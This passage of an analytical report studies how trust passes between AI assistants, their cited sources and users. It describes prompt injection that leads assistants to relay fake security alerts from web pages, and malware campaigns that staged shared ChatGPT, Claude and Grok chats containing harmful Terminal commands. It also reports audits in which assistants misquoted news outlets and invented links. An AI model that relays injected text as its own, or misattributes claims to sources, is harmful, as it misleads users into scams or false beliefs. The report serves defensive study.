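| Fake alert in plain text | No specific proposal | Train the model to ignore injected instructions; monitor for attacks |

The proposals for links and images look practical. An address has to be copied exactly to work, so software could compare the addresses in an answer with those on the page and mark the ones that match. Not loading images would make some answers less useful, such as a summary of a recipe with photographs, but the assistant could show a placeholder and let the user decide whether to load the image.

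Plain text is harder to deal with because summaries reword their sources, so software often can't match a sentence in the answer to one on the page. The fake Google warning in Figueroa's example contained only words and a phone number, and all three of Ahmeti's specific measures would have missed it. Figueroa suggests visually separating the AI's text from quoted source material. This would help with text openly presented as quotation, but the fake warning appeared as part of the AI's own text, so the software would first have to work out that it came from the source. Figueroa also advises companies that use Gemini to scan its summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language before anyone reads them, which may be more useful here.

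A label for links also has to give users useful information. A general "from the web" label would appear on nearly every link in an answer based on a web search, so users would have little reason to keep noticing it. Naming the site would be more informative. The label would also need to be something that text in the answer can't imitate, since scammers already draw fake browser windows inside web pages and could just as easily write a fake label.

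### How many people would be fooled

Permiso's tests show that an outsider's text can appear in ChatGPT's answers. The researchers played the victim themselves, so the tests didn't measure how many people would believe the text or click the link. Underhill's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (2026) quotes Ahmeti as saying that people's learned distrust of suspicious emails "does not transfer" to AI summaries. That may be true, but Permiso did not measure it. Underhill also notes that the Copilot findings did not indicate widespread attacks.

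No published experiment seems to measure how often people obey text that an assistant relays from a web page. Such an experiment would show people the same notice on the original page, in an assistant's summary, or in a summary that names the page next to the notice, and record who clicks. The difference in clicks between the two summaries would show how much naming the page helps.

The closest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice that something is wrong when they use AI agents that the researchers have secretly compromised. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering a question using web search. Participants saw one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent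 produced something suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something, all tasks | Noticed something, web search task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 50% |

Even with the alert, three quarters of people noticed nothing across the tasks as a whole. Only 2.7% of those who saw the opening notice correctly identified the attack. People with technical expertise did no better than others. Li and colleagues think the alert helped most where checking was easy, as with search results, and least where it took more work, as with travel plans.

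These figures probably make the alert look somewhat better than it was. An alert that interrupts people to point out suspicious output is itself unusual, so some people may have reported the alert rather than the problem. Every task included an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people would report something odd about an honest answer. The 50% figure is also probably based on about 20 people, since the results list 60 participants in the alert group and each did a third of the tasks. However, the paper's description of its method lists about 100 people in each of the three groups, while its results list 183, 60 and 60.

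The web search task is also only a rough match for ChatGPhish. In the task, the attack used a fake citation to disable the agent's search tool, and nobody had to decide whether to click a scam link. A person could notice nothing odd about a fake account alert and still ignore it because they were busy, or feel uneasy and click anyway.

Li and colleagues also found that participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

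## Shared chats used to spread malware from official AI domains

Chat sharing gives attackers a more direct route than planting text in a web page, which relies on someone asking an assistant to summarise it. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI) can publish a conversation as a page on the AI company's own domain, so an attacker can arrange what appears at an authentic address.

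OpenAI's help page *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone with the link can open a chat shared from a personal account, and that shared chats are anonymous by default. Users can also share a single response without the rest of the conversation, which lets an attacker publish ChatGPT's answer and leave out the request that produced it.

### The disk-space chats of December 2025

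On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infection on a customer's Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two results near the top led to a shared ChatGPT chat and a shared Grok chat. The user opened the ChatGPT chat and found numbered steps for freeing up space, with assurances that the steps wouldn't touch personal data. One step was to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands.

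The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware asked for the user's password and used it to take full control of the computer. The Mac showed no security warning because Gatekeeper, Apple's check on downloaded apps, doesn't inspect commands that people paste into Terminal. Security researchers call this type of attack, in which victims run the harmful command themselves, ClickFix. Huntress got similar results from several related searches, such as "free up storage on Mac".

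The attackers probably paid for Google ads to promote the chats, although Huntress described the chats as "highly ranked" and thought the attackers had manipulated Google's rankings. *How online search and AI can install malware*, a post on the Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company, describes repeating the search and finding the ChatGPT link at the top of the sponsored results. Jonathan Semon, a co-author of the Huntress report, also spoke of a sponsored result in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*, and Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the advertising accounts involved. OpenAI says shared chats aren't meant to appear in search engines' indexes, but advertisers can link to pages that aren't indexed.

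Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) mostly repeats other companies' findings, so it adds little independent evidence that the attacks happened. It is more useful for explaining how attackers prepare a chat. They prompt ChatGPT until it writes the guide they want, then share a short, clean version. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) had already found this method in a chat that claimed to explain how to install Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

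So a victim who thought ChatGPT had written the instructions may have been technically right, though Semon suggests the chat may instead have displayed text fetched from an outside file. Either way, the attacker supplied the harmful command. The victim mistook the text for ChatGPT's honest answer to a question about disk space, when it came from the attacker's instructions, which the page didn't show.

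### The fake outage notice of 2026

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a later campaign that used a fake outage notice instead of a conversation. Maharaj works for Push Security, which sells browser protection. In this campaign, people who searched for "chatgpt", or misspellings such as "chatgo", saw an ad that led to a page on chatgpt.com. The page displayed a notice that the website was unavailable because of heavy traffic, with a prompt to download the desktop app. The attacker had made the notice with a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a working web page.

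The download button led to a different website that closely copied OpenAI's download page, where the "app" was malware. The site showed this page only to ordinary visitors. When the researchers used an automated scanner, they got a harmless page about virtual reality.

The fake outage notice is a plainer case of misattribution than the disk-space chats, because visitors only had to believe that OpenAI had written it, as with the fake account alert in Permiso's tests. The visible clues were two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT". Someone who had never seen a shared page would have little reason to know that a real outage notice doesn't have them.

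### Which checks could have helped

The usual advice is to check the address before trusting a page. In both campaigns, this gave false comfort.

| What a visitor could check | Disk-space chat | Fake outage page |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Genuine | Genuine, until the download button |
| Secure connection | Yes | Yes |
| How the link was promoted | Sponsored result | Sponsored result |
| What the page asked for | Pasting an unreadable command | Installing an app from another site |

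OpenAI's help page still advises users to confirm that a shared link "uses the chatgpt.com domain and comes from a trusted sender". The malicious pages would have passed the first check. The second makes sense for a link from a colleague, but someone who clicks an ad has no sender to assess, only an advertiser. Malwarebytes recommends opening the menu beside the ad to see the advertiser's verified name, which could have exposed the attacker before the victim reached the page. But few people would bother when the ad shows the address they wanted.

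The rest of the address gave only an obscure clue to what the page was. Links to shared chats begin with chatgpt.com/share/, so a careful reader could tell that a page was someone's conversation. But the fake outage page's address began with chatgpt.com/s/. OpenAI now says on its help page that such links are for scheduled tasks (instructions ChatGPT carries out at set times), so looking up the address would not have explained the page. Some people overlook even the browser's lock icon, so expecting users to interpret the end of a web address seems optimistic.

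Checking the domain again at the next step would have worked better, because the outage page sent people to a site that didn't belong to OpenAI. Sophos' *進化する悪意* (roughly, "Evolving Malice") describes a similar step in another campaign from December 2025, where shared ChatGPT chats about cleaning up a Mac sent readers to an imitation of GitHub that contained the harmful command. But someone who has just confirmed that one address is genuine may feel they have already been careful.

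In the disk-space chat, the command was on the genuine page, so victims would have had to judge the command itself. The Eclectic Light Company points out that most of it was scrambled, which should have aroused suspicion, and that it openly included *curl*, a tool for downloading files. The password prompt was also slightly wrong, asking for a "System Password" and showing the characters as the user typed them, whereas the real prompt hides them. These clues would help someone who knows Terminal well, but such a person is less likely to need a guide to clearing disk space. The script was also already running by the time the password prompt appeared.

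Kaspersky suggests pasting the command into a chatbot and asking whether it is safe, which requires no technical knowledge. When Kaspersky tried this with the fake Atlas instructions, ChatGPT warned against following them. A victim who trusted ChatGPT could therefore have avoided the attack by asking it directly, but they would first have needed a reason to ask.

### Trust in the search result, the domain and the assistant

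Huntress says the attack exploited several kinds of trust at once. Three of them affect whether people extend their trust in an assistant to a stranger's text. People may trust the search result because they assume Google wouldn't put a harmful page at the top. They may trust the domain because they assume OpenAI is responsible for everything on chatgpt.com. Or they may think the assistant wrote the text, and trust it because the assistant has given them good advice about computers before.

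We can't tell from the incidents how much each contributed, because every victim of the disk-space chats encountered all three together. Huntress says one victim believed they were following a trusted assistant's advice, but it doesn't quote the victim or explain how it knows. The victim may have cared only that the page looked tidy and came up first. Malwarebytes notes that attackers had already spread AMOS through ads for fake software pages on GitHub, so people will follow such instructions even when no assistant appears to have written them.

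Security software judges pages partly by their domain, and Maharaj points out that it treats chatgpt.com and claude.ai as safe. Attackers would benefit from getting past these filters even if the domain made no difference to visitors, so their move to official domains doesn't by itself show that users trust those domains more.

One campaign comes close to a before-and-after comparison. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows a group of attackers from 8 April to 14 June 2026. Until early May, their ads led to imitation download pages on GitLab, a site for programmers. After that, the ads led almost entirely to shared chats on claude.ai. Trend Micro recorded 753 visits in the first six days, 294 in the nine days from 6 May, when the attackers switched, and 337 between 21 May and 14 June.

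Trend Micro calls the switch a significant escalation, although traffic was much lower afterward. The drop doesn't show that the shared chats worked less well, because the number of visits probably depends mainly on how many ads the attackers bought. A better comparison would use the share of visitors who ran the command on each kind of page, which Trend Micro doesn't report. It would still be unclear how much of any difference came from the domain, because the attackers changed the page's format at the same time.

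### How the companies mark and remove shared pages

The shared ChatGPT chat that Kaspersky examined began with the line "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". The line is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers that the anonymous person could have steered the answer and hidden part of the exchange. Naming ChatGPT as a speaker could also make the advice seem more reliable. Semon proposed a blunter notice that would identify the page as a shared conversation and tell people not to run commands or download anything from it.

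Anthropic uses more direct wording on Claude artifacts, which are small pages or apps that Claude makes and users can publish. Each has the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified". In July 2026, people searching Bing for Claude's desktop app reached an artifact that imitated the app's download page and sent them to malware. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations despite the notice.

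The notice evidently didn't stop everyone, but we don't know how many visitors read it and left. It appears on every artifact, harmless or not, so people are likely to start ignoring it. "Unverified" also may not mean much to a visitor who thinks they are on Anthropic's own download page. A notice that reads "Anthropic did not make this page" would address that mistake more directly.

The companies have said more about removing pages than about labelling them. Anthropic banned the accounts that Trend Micro reported, disabled their chats and said it was adding protections against abuse of the sharing feature. It had also removed the July artifact before Huntress published its findings on 22 July, but Huntress still saw infections from the linked download site in August. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* says Anthropic introduced the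 artifact notice in response to earlier abuse, but Huntress doesn't confirm this.

OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's questions, and xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies". OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the notice on shared chats since the December attacks. Its help page tells users how to report a shared chat, but users who don't recognise that a chat is malicious are unlikely to report it.

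### How many people were affected

No one has published a reliable count of victims. Most available figures count people who saw a page, not people whose computers were infected. One comes from Moonlock Lab's research on a February 2026 campaign involving Claude artifacts, which appears in Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026).

| Campaign | Figure | What it counts |
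|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chats leading to a fake GitHub page, December 2025 (Sophos) | 18,100 | Presses of the "Copy" button |
| Claude artifacts and a parallel variant, February 2026 (Anvilogic) | More than 15,600 | People exposed |
| Claude shared chats, May and June 2026 (Trend Micro) | 626 | Visits |
| Claude artifact, July 2026 (TechRadar) | More than 7,000 | Page views |

The Sophos figure is the most informative because it records an action, pressing "Copy" on the attackers' fake GitHub pages. The attackers had built a counter into the pages, and Sophos was able to read it. It stood at 3,512 on 15 December and 18,100 three days later. The counter was designed to ignore repeat presses from the same IP address. But some people who pressed "Copy" may never have run the command, some may have been security researchers, and others could have reached the page without going through a shared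 chat. Sophos also gives a total of 29,180 for a later set of sites, but the figures it lists for them add up to only about 23,000.

Huntress sees infections only among its own customers, while the 7,000 views of the July artifact came from anyone who opened the page. Dividing the 29 organisations by those views would therefore not give a valid infection rate.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they sometimes claim more than their data support. Trend Micro, for example, refers to "over 2,000 victims" when it had counted visits. There is some outside confirmation that the attacks were real. The Mac blog infected a virtual Mac by following the disk-space instructions, and Google acted against the advertisers. Reports of similar attacks also need checking before being added up. Huntress lists a fake download page for OpenAI's Codex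 as another variant, but Osmani and Waizel (2026), in *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign*, place it on Google Sites, where anyone can build a website, not on an AI company's domain.

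## News organisations quoted by AI assistants

The attackers behind the shared-chat campaigns used an AI company's name to make their own text look safe. With news, trust can also transfer from the source to the assistant. Suppose an assistant answers a question about a strike and names the BBC as its source. A reader may believe the answer because they trust the BBC, which is sensible if the answer reports the BBC's story accurately. If it doesn't, the reader attributes the assistant's words to BBC journalists, the opposite of the mistake Alexa users made when they attributed other companies' words to Amazon.

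### Who gets news from chatbots, and who trusts it

Chatbots are still a minor source of news for most people. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), a chapter in the *Digital News Report 2026*, puts weekly use at 10% of respondents worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%, against 5% in the oldest) and among people who follow the news closely. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that about one in five Britons use AI to access news, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026), though the two surveys may not define use in the same way.

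People also come across AI-written news without opening a chatbot. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of survey respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

In the *Digital News Report*, 20% of respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The 20% mostly reflects the views of people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 17% of them trust it, compared with 44% of users. This gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, because people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them. The Reuters Institute leans towards that explanation, since getting news from a chatbot is still a fairly deliberate choice.

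About half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. A third find it hard to tell what is true, while 24% find it easy. Users with these doubts have good reason to look for signs that an answer is reliable, and the most obvious sign is a familiar outlet's name.

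### Trust in the outlet and trust in the answer

The most striking figures on outlets' names come from a study that publishers paid for. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned a consultancy to study how AI affects its members. The study included an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people, which the AOP describes as nationally representative of the UK. The AOP published these results in July in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026).

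| Trust in the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | More than 90% |
| Neither trusted nor distrusted | About 25% |
| Completely distrusted | About 10% |

Reeves concludes that citing premium publishers makes the whole AI interface seem more reliable. The AOP had an interest in this conclusion, since Reeves argues in the same article that AI companies depend on publishers and should do more to support them. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but they are hard to interpret because Reeves's articles omit the wording of the questions and don't make clear whether "90% trust" means that 90% of people trusted the answer or that the average score was 90 out of 100. The articles also don't report how many people completely trusted or completely distrusted a source, and in a sample of 1,000 these groups could be small.

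Reeves calls the result a "direct correlation", but the same people gave both ratings, and some people tend to trust whatever they read while others tend to doubt it. If half the sample trusted nearly every source and nearly every answer, and the other half trusted almost none, the results would look much like those in the table, even if removing the citations would not have changed anyone's mind. Finding an answer convincing could also have led people to think better of the outlet it cited, and people who had just given one high rating may have given another simply to be consistent.

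The middle row may simply reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who picks the midpoint of one scale will often pick the midpoint of the next, so if Ipsos counted only ratings above the midpoint as trust, most people who were neutral about the source would count as not trusting the answer. Reeves instead takes the row to mean that a neutral source isn't good enough for AI users.

The experiment with Google News and the Drudge Report is better evidence that an outlet can raise the standing of whoever relays it, because the researchers decided which outlet each person saw. But it's older and doesn't involve AI. Experiments that vary the citations on an AI answer can test the same thing for assistants. So the AOP is probably right that good sources help, but its survey can't show by how much. The survey also seems to have measured trust in an answer, and a reader can believe an answer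 because it cites the BBC without trusting the assistant more afterwards.

### Reading the names without opening the links

Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people who use AI to find news. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), participants scanned the citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN and took those names as a sign that the answer was credible, often without clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, recalled some participants calling this "a transitive property", meaning that because they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them.

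The inference also requires that the AI's answer match what CNN reported. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), suggests that most people assume it does. CNTI interviewed 53 people in the United States and India, who shared their screens and talked through their use of chatbots. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, then judged the answer by the sites they saw. Many spoke of the chatbot as having "read" its sources, and so assumed that it reported them correctly. Links are supposed to make errors easier to catch, but one American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

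CNTI's interviewees sometimes checked an answer, either because it contradicted what they already believed or because a mistake could have serious consequences, as with legal rights. They most often checked by asking a second chatbot. Much news sounds plausible and concerns nothing urgent, so false statements in it would get very little scrutiny.

Both studies were small. CNTI recruited people who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news, and it avoids saying how common any behaviour was. Its interviews also complicate the publishers' story. Many interviewees had a low opinion of the news media in general and a fairly high opinion of chatbots. The Americans disagreed about which outlets were credible, so a name that reassures one reader could put off another.

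Readers can also only recognise the names that an assistant shows. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, and *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew on those outlets more than on the BBC. A reader scanning for familiar names who doesn't see the BBC might assume it hadn't covered the story.

### How often people click

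One widely repeated figure makes people seem less willing to open sources than they probably are. In the 27 countries where the *Digital News Report* asked, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* put the 4% beside the 44% of active users who trust AI news, under a heading that said almost nobody clicks through. But the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. Among those users, the share who say they click often is

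4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44, or roughly 44%.

Because both figures are rounded, the true value could be between about 37% and 53%. The estimate also relies on what people say they do, and the Reuters Institute warns that they may misremember or give the answer that sounds better.

The AOP's survey, which also measured stated intentions, gives lower figures, perhaps because it asked about a response on the screen rather than general habits. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary at the top and 41% for an ordinary Google search.

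It is unclear whether trusting an outlet makes people more likely to visit it, because the AOP has described its result in three ways. Reeves's July article says trust increases clicking and almost half of those who trust a source would click a link. Reeves's *AOP CRUNCH*, an account of an industry event, says trust does not increase clicking. The AOP's *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), on its own website, says the more people trust a source, the more likely they are to accept the answer without clicking.

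The numbers behind these statements are less dramatic. After reading an answer, 32% of people who completely trusted the sources would stop there, as would 35% of those who completely distrusted them. People with milder opinions were less likely to stop. Perhaps those with complete trust felt they had their answer, while those with complete distrust saw no point in visiting a site they wouldn't believe. If links are meant to help readers catch errors, the people with complete trust matter more, because they have the least reason to suspect one.

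Chatbot users who click through often seem to have doubts. According to The Decoder, 44% do so to verify the news and 43% to find out about the source. Wanting more detail is still the most common reason, at 51%, but search and social media users give that reason more often than chatbot users do.

### How well answers matched their sources in 2025

In the largest test of how correctly AI assistants report their sources, they often made mistakes, so relying on a familiar name can do harm. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and two other criteria. The table shows the share of answers with a significant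 issue, which the EBU and BBC define as one that could materially mislead the user.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's results raised the averages considerably. Across the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, and about 18% had a significant sourcing issue.

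On sourcing, the journalists judged whether an assistant's source supported its claims, a step most of CNTI's interviewees skipped. In one answer, Perplexity said that Tagesschau, a German news programme, had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau article it cited did not describe it that way. In another, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, it cited a BBC article but changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

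Some errors damaged an outlet's reputation more directly. Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without saying it was satire. Several assistants invented links to pages on broadcasters' websites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers who followed such a link would think the broadcaster had quietly deleted a story.

The full headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says this happens "45% of the time". That overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers whose main fault was giving no source, which doesn't necessarily misrepresent anyone. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. The 31% figure for sourcing also includes answers that gave no source, so the share that put a trusted name beside an unsupported claim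 must be lower. The audit doesn't report that share.

The journalists may also have judged the answers more harshly than an ordinary reader would, because they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This probably led the assistants to cite public broadcasters more often than they normally do, which gave them more chances to misquote one.

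Above all, the audit is now a year and a half old, and newer models have replaced those it tested. Assistants were already improving at the time. In the BBC's part of the work, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. The first round mostly tested paid versions and the second tested free ones, so a switch to better products is unlikely to explain the improvement.

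Nobody appears to have repeated the audit since. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Later tests have looked mainly at whether assistants repeat false claims. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots were more likely to challenge the falsehoods, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). The same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation that it had already corrected in published articles. An assistant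 could do well on either test and still credit the BBC with a sentence it never published, so neither test shows how far the 2025 sourcing figures have fallen.

### Who gets the blame

When a reader notices that an assistant has misreported an outlet, the outlet may lose some of that reader's trust. The EBU and BBC report cites a 2025 Ipsos survey of 2,000 UK adults for the BBC. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors.

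The BBC's figure of just over a third is higher than the 20% in the *Digital News Report* who trust news from chatbots, but it covers summaries of information generally. Many people who would let an AI summarise a recipe or a phone contract would hesitate over news.

The survey also asked about responsibility. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. Another 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when the AI had made the error. In what seems to have been a separate question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The gap between 23% and 35% suggests that the wording affected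 the answers, so it is safer to say that a substantial minority blame the outlet than to rely on either number.

It isn't clear what these people are thinking. Some may believe that the outlet wrote the summary. Others may know that an AI wrote it but assume that the outlet agreed to let the AI company use its work and should have checked the results. This assumption has some basis, since some publishers do have such agreements. A third group may know all this and still feel a little warier the next time they see the outlet's name. Telling readers who wrote the summary would correct the first belief but not the second.

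Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* concludes that an error in a summary "can dent confidence in the outlet named alongside it". This is plausible, but the 42% were predicting how they would react to an error they hadn't seen, and people are not very good at predicting what affects their trust. A reader would have to notice the error and remember which outlet the answer had named. Most readers in the Facebook experiment with celebrity sharers could not recall the outlet. The loss of trust may therefore be smaller than the survey suggests, but many readers would never realise that they had read something false.

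### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries are a clear example of AI-generated text gaining credibility from a news outlet's name. In late 2024, Apple Intelligence began condensing groups of phone notifications into a line or two of text, shown beside the icon and name of the app that had sent them. In December, a summary under the BBC News name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, and it complained to Apple. In January, another summary under the BBC's name described Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before the final had been played.

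Someone reading a ChatGPT answer at least knows that an AI is involved. On the phone's lock screen, the alert seemed to come straight from the BBC, and only a small symbol showed that software had rewritten the text. The alert had no citation to check, and its apparent source was the BBC itself, so readers had no particular reason to want one. They would have found the mistake if they had read the original notifications, but a summary is meant to save people from doing that.

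Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was a summary. In January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, as Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* also describes. Apple put other apps' summaries in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. Later that year, it brought news summaries back as an option in iOS 26, its phone software, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

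Suspending the summaries worked because it required nothing of the reader. Italics help only people who know what they mean, and someone glancing at a locked phone could easily mistake them for styling. The later warning is more explicit, but users see it when they choose their settings, possibly months before a false headline appears.

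## Extended Validation certificates and browser identity indicators

Apple used italics to show that software had rewritten a notification. Browser makers have tried for much longer to show people who runs the websites they visit, and researchers have tested these indicators since the mid-2000s. The most ambitious indicator displayed the legal name of the company running a website beside the web address. Browsers showed it there for about twelve years, then moved it out of sight when evidence suggested that it hardly affected what people did.

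### What a certificate proves

When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, the site presents a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. An ordinary certificate proves that its holder controls a domain, such as paypal.com, which the authority can check by emailing an address at the domain. The browser then sets up a connection that nobody else on the network can read or alter. For many years browsers marked such connections with a lock, but neither the certificate nor the lock shows that the site's owner is honest. A fraudster who registered a domain like paypal-account.com could get a valid certificate for it, and victims' connections to the fraudulent site would be encrypted too.

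An Extended Validation (EV) certificate also identifies the legal entity behind the site. The authority checks that the company is incorporated and has a registered office, which usually takes days or weeks and costs the owner more. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for sites with these certificates, while Chrome and Firefox put the company's name and country next to the address. Mobile browsers showed this information less consistently. A February 2016 comparison in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, found that all the major desktop browsers displayed EV information but Chrome for Android did not.

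Under the industry's guidelines, EV certificates were meant to identify the legal business behind a site and to help combat phishing, in which scammers imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or money. A scammer could copy PayPal's page exactly but shouldn't be able to get an EV certificate in PayPal's name, so the browser wouldn't show the company name, and the visitor would notice and leave. The company name is therefore a positive indicator, a sign that appears when all is well and whose absence should alert the user.

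### Bank customers and missing signs

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people hold back when positive indicators disappear. Their study didn't use EV. They recruited 67 of a real bank's customers around Harvard University and gave them small online tasks, such as reporting whether the number of pennies in the account was odd or even. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and the researchers told 20 of them that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe.

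During the last three tasks, software on the laptop changed what participants saw. It first removed the lock and the "https" from the browser. Next it replaced the picture each customer had chosen, which the bank normally displayed above the password box, with an upgrade notice that had "maintenance" misspelled. Finally, it showed a full-page warning about the site's certificate. The table shows how many participants entered their passwords anyway, leaving out those whose responses the researchers couldn't confirm.

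| What changed | Playing a role | Using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and "https" removed | 36 of 36 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture removed | 35 of 35 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 22 of 35 | 8 of 22 |

All 63 participants went ahead when the lock disappeared, but the true share of people who would stop could still be nearly 5%, and the picture was still there to reassure them. The result for the picture is harder to explain away, because the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it, and the researchers had excluded 11 customers who didn't know about the feature or had never used it.

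The warning stopped many more people, but everyone saw the changes in the same order, so some may have become suspicious before the warning appeared. People using their own accounts behaved more cautiously overall than those playing a role (p = 0.037). Studies in which participants have nothing to lose may therefore make people look more careless than they are.

### Green address bars and fake windows

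*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested EV in September 2006, before many sites had adopted it. The 27 participants tried the PayPal and Bank of the West websites in Internet Explorer 7, then judged whether each of 12 pages was genuine. One group saw green address bars on the genuine sites and had read part of the browser's help file about them. Another group saw the green bars without an explanation, and a control group never saw them.

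Some of the fake pages had lookalike addresses, such as "bankofthevvest", with two v's in place of the w. Others used a picture-in-picture attack, a working imitation of an entire browser window with its own address bar and a lock that displayed fake certificate details when clicked. Participants accepted the lookalike addresses as genuine 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, and accepted the fake windows 63% of the time.

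EV didn't help people detect either kind of fake. When the researchers asked which browser features had helped them decide, four people in the trained group mentioned the colour of the address bar, and nobody in the untrained group did. Only three of the 27 participants caught every fake window. Two of them had tried a feature that the researchers hadn't built into the imitation, and the third rejected all pop-up windows.

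People trained by reading the help file were more likely to recognise an odd-looking but genuine PayPal page, but also more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the help file's description of phishing warnings led some readers to expect one on every fake page, and to assume a page was safe if none appeared. With only about nine people in each group and several comparisons, the evidence for an effect of training is weak (p = 0.042 for the fake windows).

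The researchers had told participants to look for fakes, so people going about their ordinary business would probably notice even less. But the green bar was new in 2006, and people might have learned to use it.

### The Chrome field experiment

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people had learned over the years to use the company name that browsers showed on EV sites. The researchers worked at Google and ran the test in Chrome, its browser. In January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of users of its standard version and continued to show it to another 1%. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser. People in the first group saw only a lock on EV sites, as they would on a perfect copy of the site that had no EV certificate.

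The researchers measured what people did on these sites over two weeks.

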